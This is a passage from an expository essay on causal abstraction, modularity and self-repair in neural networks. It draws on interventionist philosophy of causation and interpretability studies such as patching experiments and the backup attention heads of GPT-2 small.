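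Baumgartner objects that the amended account can't distinguish a macro-variable that has effects from one that has none. Suppose there are two descriptions of the same network. In the first, the feature and its activations both influence the next layer. In the second, only the activations do, and the feature depends on them but has no effect of its own. The only experiment that could decide between these descriptions would change the feature while holding its activations fixed, which is impossible. Yet the amended definition always implies that the first description is correct. Baumgartner thinks this is either a bold metaphysical claim that macro-variables without effects never exist, or a convention about how to draw diagrams. Neither would be experimental evidence that a macro-variable has causal powers of its own.

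Woodward answers that two descriptions have the same causal structure if they predict the same result for every possible intervention. This seems good enough for a neural network. The equations for the activations already determine the output, so an extra power of the feature would have nothing left to explain. An engineer mainly wants to know whether she can predict the output from the feature without tracking the individual activations.

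Other philosophers have answered the older exclusion arguments similarly. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2008) take a cause to be something that makes a difference to its effect. On that account, a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one in some cases but not in others. The pigeon would still have pecked at a crimson card, so the card's being red made the difference, rather than its being scarlet. However, Gebharter (2017) argues that the theory of causal Bayes nets, the probabilistic framework behind many causal models, supports exclusion. Stern and Eva (2020) defend the interventionist reply in *Antireductionist Interventionism*.

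The amended definition has another weakness, which matters more in practice. It requires only that some possible intervention on X changes Y. Suppose that later layers use the first of two neurons but not the second, and let S be the sum of the two neurons' activations. Raising S through the first neuron changes the output, so S counts as a cause. But raising S by the same amount through the second neuron has no effect, so knowing how much S was raised isn't enough to predict whether the output will change.

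### Every way of setting the variable

Causal abstraction avoids this by considering all the low-level ways of setting a macro-variable. Each of them must have the effect that the high-level model predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as follows. Let L be the network and H a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm that the network might be running. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates edits of L into interventions on H. Then, for every edit i in some stated set,

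τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network after the edit, and "Run" gives the values of all variables once the model has run. Editing the network, running it and translating the result (the left side) must give the same values as translating the edit, applying it to the high-level model and running that model (the right side). So two edits that both translate to "set B to 1" must lead to the same high-level result.

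Their example is a task from research on animal cognition. There are two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural algorithm has a variable B1 for whether the first pair matches and a variable B2 for whether the second does, and it answers "yes" when B1 and B2 are equal. A small network can do this with inputs x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. Two neurons handle the first pair:

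h1 := max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 := max(0, x2 − x1)

Two more do the same for the second pair. Let a be the sum of the first two neurons and b the sum of the other two. The remaining layers compute

Y := max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

where zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". The proposed translation is that B1 is true when h1 = h2. The table shows what happens when an engineer sets the two neurons directly.

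| (h1, h2) | B1 | Output if the second pair matches (b = 0) | Output if it doesn't (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | True | 0, yes | 0.01, no |
| (1, 0) | False | 0.01, no | 0, yes |
| (0, 1) | False | 0.01, no | 0, yes |
| (5, 5) | True | 0.1, no | 0, yes |

Ordinary inputs produce only the patterns in the first three rows. The pair of neurons passes the test on those patterns, because both ways of making B1 false have the same effect. The variable is therefore the pair, not either neuron by itself.

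A second network output, Z := h1, would indicate whether x1 is larger than x2. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both make B1 false, but Z would be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The pair would therefore fail with respect to Z, because B1 being false does not determine the value of Z, just as a medium total does not determine the effect of cholesterol.

The last row shows a different kind of failure, in which the pattern (5, 5) counts as a match under the translation but the network processes it as a mismatch. The claim about B1 is true only for some edits, usually those that set values a real input could produce.

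Researchers test such claims by patching the relevant activations, making the corresponding change in the algorithm and checking whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree. In trained networks the relevant groups are seldom sets of neurons, so researchers usually start by changing the coordinates of the activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the matching task, no grouping of individual neurons fitted the algorithm, but that rotating the activation space revealed variables that did.

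### How many explanations fit one small network

A pattern of activations can therefore be a causal variable in a precise sense. But a network might meet the condition for many algorithms at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1. One of several ways to compute this function is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

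The first of two searches found 85 parts of the network that still compute the function when everything else is removed. The neurons in each part can be assigned logic gates in many ways that are consistent with how the neurons respond to one another. Each assignment is one interpretation of the part, and there were 535.8 interpretations per part on average, or 45,543 in all.

The second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that match the algorithms' variables under patching. It found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

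The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several functions at once, up to about four, reduced the numbers, but not to one. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working parts.

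These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one layer computes a variable and the next layer copies it, the variable is in both places. The 45,543 interpretations also passed a weaker test than the 159, since they only had to fit local responses. And a function with four possible inputs gives an experimenter few chances to tell algorithms apart. Still, two different algorithms passed the patching test perfectly in the same network, which is striking because researchers normally offer perfect accuracy as evidence that they have found the right algorithm.

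### What an unrestricted map can find

The choice of coordinates makes the problem worse. A rotation corresponds to the assumption that features are directions, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, provided that:

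- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order.

Roughly, this works because the activations in each layer identify the input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's variables and use those as new coordinates. After an intervention on those coordinates, the map can output activations that lead to the result the algorithm requires. Because the map does the computing, the network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce every answer.

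The proof shows that such maps exist, not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On the matching task, rotations fitted the natural algorithm well in early layers and badly in the third, which one might take to show where the network carries out the algorithm. Non-linear maps fitted it nearly perfectly in every layer, and reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

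The next experiments used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which represents the order of the names. Non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though those models can't do the task. A linear map did well only once the largest model had learned the task.

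The maps did not always work. On the matching task, accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the maps still being too small. Accuracy was also low when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, which suggests the map had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses.

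### Which maps explain anything

The theorem revives an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object runs almost any program if the mapping between them is liberal enough. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to respect causes and counterfactuals. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that their own condition includes this requirement and that the theorem still applies to it.

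They illustrate the worry with another circuit for the matching task. It has two inner variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. If we rename D1 as B1 and define B2 as true when D1 and D2 are equal, then B2 is true exactly when the second pair matches, so in the new coordinates the circuit looks just like the natural algorithm. But changing B1 while keeping B2 the same requires flipping D1 and D2 together, and the output changes only because of D2.

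Many people would deny that this circuit runs the natural algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard share some of that reluctance, but they don't think interventionism alone can justify it. With the recoded variables, one can correctly predict what interventions would do and work out how to control the circuit. They are inclined to accept the mapping if the only aim is to explain one fixed table of inputs and outputs.

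A map is usually meant to predict behaviour on new inputs as well as fit the old cases. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second, and then sees arrows in place of the faces. If she has a separate variable for whether the second pair matches, she only has to work out whether the arrows match and can then proceed as before, so we can predict from the natural algorithm that she will cope. A map that only fits the old cases gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer maps whose variables are native to how the system works, because those are more likely to predict its behaviour on new inputs. They cite an experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

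They do not fix one permitted class of maps, and they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained model that required a non-linear map, and linear maps have worked well in language models. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, sometimes store information non-linearly. A search limited to linear maps would then miss real variables, while a search that allowed any map would find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks in general. Testing the maps on new inputs gives some protection, and their own maps failed such a test when the names in the inputs changed.

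### Refuted, or relative to a choice of variables

Whether the circuit's record of the first pair causes its output depends on the choice of variables, because that choice determines what stays fixed. If an engineer flips D1 and holds D2 fixed, the output stays the same. If she flips D1 and holds B2 fixed, she has to flip D2 as well, so the output changes. Both results are correct answers to different questions. Woodward's definition of a direct cause is also relative to a set of variables.

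Non-uniqueness doesn't refute a causal claim that specifies its variables and the map between them and the activations, because the effect of each edit to the activations is the same under every description. If two explanations imply different results for some edit, an engineer can test them by making it. If they imply the same result for every edit, they are more like two coordinate systems for one landscape than rival theories. But a high patching score doesn't show that the network runs one algorithm and not another, at least when nobody has limited the allowed maps in advance.

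For claims about goals, however, relativity is a problem. Someone who reports that an edit changed the ticket-buying model's goal means more than that the goal changed in some coordinates. With enough freedom in choosing coordinates, a researcher could probably find a "goal" variable even in a network with random weights. The report is more credible if the researcher chose a simple class of maps beforehand, for reasons that don't depend on the result, and if later layers respond directly to the variable. It is more credible still if a map fitted on train tickets also predicts what the same edit does when the model books hotels.

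## Modularity, the requirement that one mechanism can change alone

Modularity is the assumption that one equation of a causal model can change while all the others continue to hold. A researcher who has found a variable for a neural network's goal relies on this assumption when she predicts what changing that variable will do. Suppose she switches the ticket-buying model's goal from saving money to saving time and predicts that it will book the fastest train. She assumes that the model still registers fares and journey times as it did before, and that it still picks the train that best serves its goal. If the edit altered either process, the bookings could change for reasons other than the new goal.

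### Replacing one term of a product

Pearl builds modularity into his models. Each equation represents a separate mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes these mechanisms to be "autonomous" in the econometric sense, meaning that it is possible to disrupt any one of them without disrupting the rest.

In probabilistic terms, autonomy gives a simple formula. If the diagram has no loops and the background factors are independent of one another, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one term per variable, namely the probability of its value given those of its parents (pa):

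P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | pa1) × … × P(xn | pan)

An intervention that sets Xj deletes the term for Xj and keeps all the others:

P(x1, …, xn | do(Xj = xj)) = the product of P(xi | pai) over every i except j

This holds for combinations in which Xj has the value that the intervention gave it, and all other combinations get probability zero.

In the barometer example, suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days. The probability of a storm is 0.8 on those days and 0.1 on the others, and the dial reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Storms then occur on about 66% of days with a low reading. If we force the needle down, we drop the term for the dial, and the probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the ordinary rate of storms. This calculation assumes that the intervention doesn't change the relation between pressure and storms. If it did, the answer would be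 wrong, and no data from before the intervention would reveal the mistake.

Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman made this an explicit condition. Each equation in a correct causal model must still hold, at least within some range of values, when an intervention sets the left-hand variable of another equation. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) connect this condition to the principle that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. Much causal inference from statistics relies on that principle. They argue that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to it.

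### Neurons that serve one kind of task

Neuroscientists often use "modular" in a different sense, to mean functional specialisation, where each part of a system serves one kind of task. In the human brain, for example, understanding language and reasoning about other people's minds draw on different regions.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same organisation in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

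To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every neuron without a separate run for each. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two problems by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. In the one-unit-per-layer network from the start, H1 is 6 on input 3 and 2 on input 1, and the output rises by 3 for each unit of H1. The estimate is 4 × 3 = 12, which is exactly the effect of patching. The method is only an approximation, though. For ablating H1 from 6 to zero, it gives 6 × 3 = 18, but the true effect is 15 because the output stops falling once H1 drops below 1.

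Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To check the estimates by ablation, they took each of 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with the values from the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on the other task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average within a domain and by 2.5% across domains. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results.

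| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy on tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a domain can contain very similar tasks, such as the same arithmetic in digits and in words. But mathematics and computer code also shared more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning did. Shared vocabulary probably isn't the whole explanation either, because GPT-2, an older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

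There is good evidence that large language models have specialised neurons. These experiments show which tasks depend on which neurons, but not whether one mechanism can change alone, as causal modularity requires. Even in a network where every neuron contributed to every task, an engineer could overwrite one activation without altering how the other neurons compute theirs. The four domains also do not correspond to the distinction between goals and beliefs. Two of the social tasks require working out what an agent believes or wants, but the neurons involved help a model describe someone else's goal, which is different from having one.

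### The toaster and the carburettor

The parts of household machines are often specialised without being causally modular. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, gives the example of a toaster. Heat expands a sensor, which closes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls a catch that releases a lever, and the lever pushes the rack open. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but the two are bolted together, so as long as the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever.

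Cartwright argues against the idea that every effect has a cause of its own, which can set it to any value in its range without changing the other effects. She calls systems like this "epistemically convenient" because they make it easy to run randomised experiments, and she suspects that people believe in them mainly because they are convenient. If modularity were part of what causation is, nobody could build a bomb that cannot be defused, or seal a machine in a vacuum so that opening the case disturbed every step at once. Or, if such a machine could be built, the steps inside it would not be causes and effects, however ordinary they looked.

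Hausman answers that the causes we usually mention are incomplete. The lever moves the rack only because of the bolts, and the bolts don't help to break the circuit, so each effect has a cause of its own that an experimenter could vary. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this the kind of toaster it is, and so part of the reason its causal laws are what they are, rather than a cause operating inside it. Toasters built to this design always have the bolts in place, so there is no variation in the bolts to experiment with.

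Cartwright, in *Causation*, adds the carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel and air. In simplified form, her equations are:

fuel in chamber := a function of airflow, pumped fuel and fuel leaving the tube
airflow := a function of air pressure in the chamber
fuel leaving the tube := a function of fuel in the tube and air pressure in the chamber
air pressure in the chamber := a function of piston suction and the throttle setting

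All four functions also depend on the shape of the chamber. Engineers design it this way because using one piece of metal for several jobs saves space and material. But nobody can then redesign one function by itself. A mechanic who widened the air passage to let more fuel through would also change the drop in pressure that sucks the fuel in, and would probably make things worse.

Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers that an intervention overrides an equation rather than changing its parameters. For example, two falling objects have accelerations a1 = g and a2 = g. Nobody can change gravity for only one of them, but catching the first makes a1 zero and leaves a2 equal to g. Similarly, a flow regulator on the carburettor's tube would set the amount of fuel leaving it without changing the chamber. Pearl adds that the mathematics doesn't require anyone to be able to carry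 out the intervention. Scientists can define the effect of smoking on cancer even when no available policy stops smoking directly, and can sometimes estimate it from experiments they can run.

This seems right about the carburettor, as long as the question is what happens when a variable takes a new value. It doesn't help a mechanic who wants to know what a new chamber would do. The toaster is a harder case, because anyone who moves the rack by hand also moves the lever, unless she first removes the bolts, which changes the machine.

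In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, Cartwright (2002) criticized Hausman and Woodward directly. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accepted that her comments had exposed gaps in their argument and reconstructed it.

### Organisms that reorganise

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell found a different problem in genetics. Biologists often study a gene by disabling it, or "knocking it out", and comparing the result with a normal organism. They usually assume that the remaining genes still interact as before. In 2009, following the biologist Ralph Greenspan, Mitchell described a hypothetical network in which an intervention on one gene changes causal relations throughout the network. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward discuss this example in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* (2023).

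A knockout experiment can mislead if removing one gene changes how another works. Suppose that two genes, A and B, each contribute 1 to a trait, so that T := A + B = 2. Knocking out A should lower T to 1. But if the organism reorganises without A and the equation becomes T := 2B, the trait stays at 2. A biologist who concludes that A does nothing is right about the altered organism, but she wanted to understand the normal one, in which A supplies half the trait.

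In this organism, unlike in the toaster, the experimenter can change one variable by itself. But the intervention also changes the equations she needs to interpret the result.

### Finer variables, and modularity by degrees

One interventionist reply is that modularity may fail because the model uses the wrong variables. Suppose that the organism doubles B's contribution when it detects the loss of A. If we add a variable S, which is 2 when A is missing and 1 otherwise, then T := A + S × B holds both before and after the knockout. The equation for T seemed to change only because the model left out S.

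The right variables may also be coarser. Weinberger and colleagues point out that where a coffee cup's owner sits may very slightly affect the exact positions of the cup's atoms through gravity, but for practical purposes it doesn't affect the cup's position on the desk. They also say that when a higher-level pattern depends too much on its underlying details, researchers have to look for stable relations at a lower level. After a move in either direction, the new model may not contain the variable that someone wanted to know about. For example, a biologist who asked what a gene does might get a correct model of molecular signals instead.

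Weinberger and colleagues also treat modularity as a matter of degree. Two coupled springs are modular to the extent that stretching one can change how it pulls without changing how the other pulls. Approximate independence over the relevant period is often enough. Rainfall can count as an outside influence on crops in a five-year study, even if farming slowly changes the climate. They note that researchers who assume modularity in gene networks often have good evidence for it. If disabling a gene completely reorganised the network, in a different way for each gene, they think it would be an open question whether to speak of the network's causal structure at all.

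On this view, many systems are modular, but modularity isn't logically required. Those who hold it concede much of what Cartwright wanted. Cartwright doesn't want to discard modularity. She thinks "how much would Y change if an intervention changed X by one unit?" is a good question about modular systems, and that other systems call for other questions.

When experimenters have no clean way to change one mechanism alone, they can subtract the part of the change that came by another route, as with exercise and obesity. Cartwright points out that researchers who assume a clean intervention are in effect subtracting zero, and that they need evidence for that zero as they would for any other number. Experimenters can also hold part of the system constant. In *The Manipulated Mechanism*, Goodman-Wilson (2011) describes how the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied nerve cells, in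 which voltage and current affect each other through feedback loops. They used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage constant, which broke the loops and let them measure the current.

### A run with fixed weights

A neural network looks at first like an ideal modular system. Overwriting an activation changes the inputs that later functions receive but not the functions themselves. The computer runs the same code with the same weights whatever values the activations take, even when an engineer overwrites a thousand of them at once. Nothing in the network corresponds to bolts between a lever and a rack, and the network's equations don't change during the run as those of Mitchell's organism do. Backup components may respond to the overwriting, but they do so through equations that were already there.

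This is an advantage over genetics, but it holds by construction, so it would hold equally for an untrained network with random weights. It is therefore not evidence that a researcher has divided the network into meaningful parts, or that this network has a goal that someone could change while leaving its information about fares intact.

### Belief, goal and action as separate equations

The claim about the ticket-buying model needs a coarser causal model. Let X be the timetable and fares in the input, and I the user's instructions. A natural proposal is:

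B := f_B(X), what the model takes the fares and journey times to be
G := f_G(I), the goal
A := f_A(B, G), the train it books

The network's code does not guarantee that these equations are modular. Suppose the network registers individual fares only when its goal is to save money, and otherwise fills in a typical fare for the route. As long as every user asks for the cheapest train, the three equations fit perfectly. When an engineer sets G to "save time", the equation for B stops holding, because the registered fares no longer track the real ones.

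An interventionist could repair this model by adding an arrow from G to B, so that B := f_B(X, G). The new equations may be modular, but in them changing the goal also changes what the system takes to be true, so a change in the bookings could no longer be attributed to the goal apart from belief. Whether any network has a goal separate enough from its beliefs for the simpler equations to hold is an empirical question.

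Overlapping features can link coarse variables more tightly. In the network that stored three features in two neurons, the three raw readouts always summed to zero, so no edit could change one and leave the other two alone. A coarse model with a separately adjustable variable for each readout would be wrong about that network, just as a model with an independent rack would be wrong about the toaster. Using the two neurons as the variables restores modularity, since an engineer can set either one without changing the other, but the model then has no variables for the features, which were the reason for the experiment.

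In practice, modularity at this level will probably be partial, and researchers can measure the degree. Suppose the registered fares match the real ones in 98 of 100 timetables before the goal edit. The equation for B still holds if they match in 97 afterwards, but not if they match in only 60. A similar check on A would change the registered fares and journey times after the edit and see whether the bookings respond as f_A predicts for the new goal. The condition for causal abstraction already covers such cases, provided that some of the edits change B and G together. Tests that patch one variable at a time could miss a failure of modularity.

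### Editing an activation and editing a weight

All of this assumes that the engineer edits activations. Editing weights is different because a language model uses the same weights at every token position, so one weight appears in many equations, as the shape of the chamber does in Cartwright's example.

Suppose a model reads three tokens with inputs 1, 2 and 3. At each position t it computes H(t) := max(0, w × X(t)) with the same weight w = 2, and it outputs the sum of the three results. The table compares two edits that both lower H(2) from 4 to 2.

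| Edit | H(1) | H(2) | H(3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Overwrite H(2) with 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Change w from 2 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Overwriting H(2) replaces the mechanism for H(2) alone, whereas changing w alters the mechanisms for H(1), H(2) and H(3). The weight edit is a fat-handed intervention on H(2) because it also affects the output through H(1) and H(3).

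A weight edit is still a clean intervention on the weight if the causal model includes a variable W for it, with arrows to all three positions. The fall from 12 to 6 is then the effect of changing W. As in the dispute about the toaster's bolts, one can treat a weight as a cause among others or as part of what determines the equations, so anyone making a claim about an edit has to specify which variable it concerns.

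An engineer might edit the ticket-buying model's weights to change how it processes the word "cheapest" in the user's instructions. But the model applies the same weights wherever it reads a fare. Editing the activation at "cheapest" instead doesn't change the functions the model applies at the fare positions, though it may change the inputs those functions receive from earlier in the text.

Engineers can make a weight edit more selective. If a layer multiplies the activations x at each position by a matrix M, they can add a small matrix that responds to one direction v and writes another vector u. The layer's result at each position then becomes

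Mx + (v · x)u

and the edit has no effect where the activations are at right angles to v. Superposition limits how far this can go. In the three-feature network, with v equal to f1, the edit adds u at positions where only feature 1 is active and subtracts half of u where only feature 2 or only feature 3 is active. In a network with thousands of dimensions the unwanted part would usually be much smaller, except between correlated features.

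### Further training

Training is a much broader intervention than editing weights by hand. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts every trainable weight, roughly according to how much that weight contributed to the error. A company that retrains the ticket-buying model on examples of fast trains may therefore change the equations for belief, goal and action together, even if no example rewards a mistake about fares.

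Specialised neurons may limit the damage. Han and colleagues suggest that when different kinds of computation share neurons, an update that improves one tends to disturb the others, and that this may be partly why models come to separate them. They did not train models to test this, and their domains are much broader than a belief about fares and a preference for cheap ones. If they are right, functional specialisation could make training more modular in the causal sense than the mathematics alone guarantees.

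Training also brings back Mitchell's problem. An animal with a knocked-out gene usually develops without it from the start, so the rest of the organism has time to adapt. A network's weights are fixed during a single run, so they can't adapt to the ablation of a component, but they can if engineers continue training the network afterwards. Suppose they remove a component, train the model for another week and find that it books train tickets as well as before. The component may have been useless, or the new weights may have taken over its work. Testing the original network with the component ablated and no further training rules out compensation by new weights.

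## Self-repair, and which causal assumption it breaks

Even with fixed weights, a network can compensate for damage within a single run, which researchers call self-repair. When someone ablates a component, later components change their outputs in response, and the network's final output barely changes. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that effects along different causal paths do not cancel. Modularity still holds because the other components' equations stay the same, even though the network seems to reorganise around the gap.

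### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some of these 26 heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

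To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the model could still do the task. Its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble the originals even in the intact model. The other four resemble them less and may, for example, copy both names.

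Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same case in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They set the heads' outputs to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had replaced them with averages. The intact margin in the 2026 experiments was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Falls in margin from ablating each head alone, added up | Fall in margin from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
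| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone did little damage, but removing both did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

Each head adds its output to a running total from which the model computes its scores, so one can also calculate each head's direct contribution. In the intact model, the name movers contribute about 2.52 to the margin. When Gong and colleagues removed them, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads' contribution rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. So the eight backups supplied only about half of the compensation. Part of the rest may come from two heads that normally lower the right name's score. Wang and colleagues had also found these heads, which may keep the model from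 being overconfident.

### Total and direct effects

These figures measure two different quantities. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream is free to respond. Apart from its sign, this is the contrast that Mueller and colleagues call the indirect effect. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original value. If Z is the component, with normal value z and new value z′:

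Direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′), all other components at their original values) − Y(do(Z = z))

For the name movers, the total effect of ablation is a fall of 0.28 and the direct effect is a fall of about 2.5. Ablation normally measures the total effect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same gap in a seven-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally suppress the leading answer also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them, but this model was trained without dropout.

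Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the gap between a head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it has an effect of only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly across texts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

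Even heads in the last layer showed some repair, although no other heads or neurons came after them. The cause is layer normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size before the model computes its scores. If a head's output points the same way as everything else in the running total, removing it makes the total smaller, and the division then scales up whatever remains. With S for the size before ablation and S′ for the size after it:

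change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimated, very roughly, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They had first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but this result made them suspect that much of it is a by-product of something else.

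### Three equations

A toy model shows which causal assumption self-repair violates. Let x be the input, P a primary component, B its backup and Y the output:

P := x
B := x − P
Y := P + B

The backup computes whatever P has left undone. The table shows what happens when x is 1.

| Operation | P | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set P to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set P to 0 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

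Setting P to 0 replaces the equation for P but leaves the equations for B and Y unchanged, so modularity holds. B is still x − P, which is now 1, and Y is still P + B. The output stays the same because lowering P by 1 lowers Y by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through B.

In causal inference, the faithfulness assumption rules out this kind of cancellation. (Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean a circuit's ability to reproduce the whole model's behaviour.) Hesslow gave the classic example of a violation in 1976, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) restates it in equations. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose the pill causes two cases per thousand women in some population and prevents two. Women who take it then get thrombosis just as often as women who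 don't, and a researcher looking only at those rates would conclude that the pill has nothing to do with thrombosis.

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, distinguish two versions of the faithfulness assumption. Under the usual version, causally linked variables are statistically dependent in passive data. Under the other, intervening on a variable changes everything downstream of it. The toy model violates both. In ordinary runs, x raises B directly and lowers it by the same amount through P, so B is always 0 and shows no dependence on x. This cancellation makes the backup dormant. When someone sets P by hand, P's effects along its two paths to the output Y also cancel, so Y does not change.

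Suppose a researcher doesn't know about B. In every ordinary run P equals Y, so she writes Y := P. She sets P to 0, predicts that Y will be 0 and observes 1. Her equation for Y has broken under an intervention on another variable, so modularity seems to have failed. She could instead write Y := x, since substituting the equation for B into the equation for Y gives Y := P + (x − P) = x. This equation survives the intervention but omits P's contribution. Adding B solves both problems, much as adding a variable for the compensating signal did in the gene knockout case.

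In Woodward's terms, P is a contributing cause of Y, because changing P changes Y when B is held fixed, but it is not a total cause, because changing P alone does not change Y. In GPT-2 small the cancellation is incomplete, so the name movers are total causes of the answer, though weak ones. Strictly speaking, faithfulness fails only when effects cancel exactly. In practice, researchers need the stronger condition that effects are large enough to detect, which a near-cancellation can violate.

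The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Mazaheri and colleagues reply that such cancellation is very likely in systems that evolution or engineers have made stable, since a control system works by cancelling disturbances. It is less obvious why a language model would have such a mechanism, because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, self-repair protects against damage that never occurs in normal use. They speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would make backup components useful.

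Rushing and Nanda explore another explanation, in which the running total is an estimate of the answer and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. The toy equation B := x − P works this way. In support, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small start copying names when given the activations that the name movers normally read. However, heads that do more basic jobs, such as recognising a repeated sequence, did not seem to have backups.

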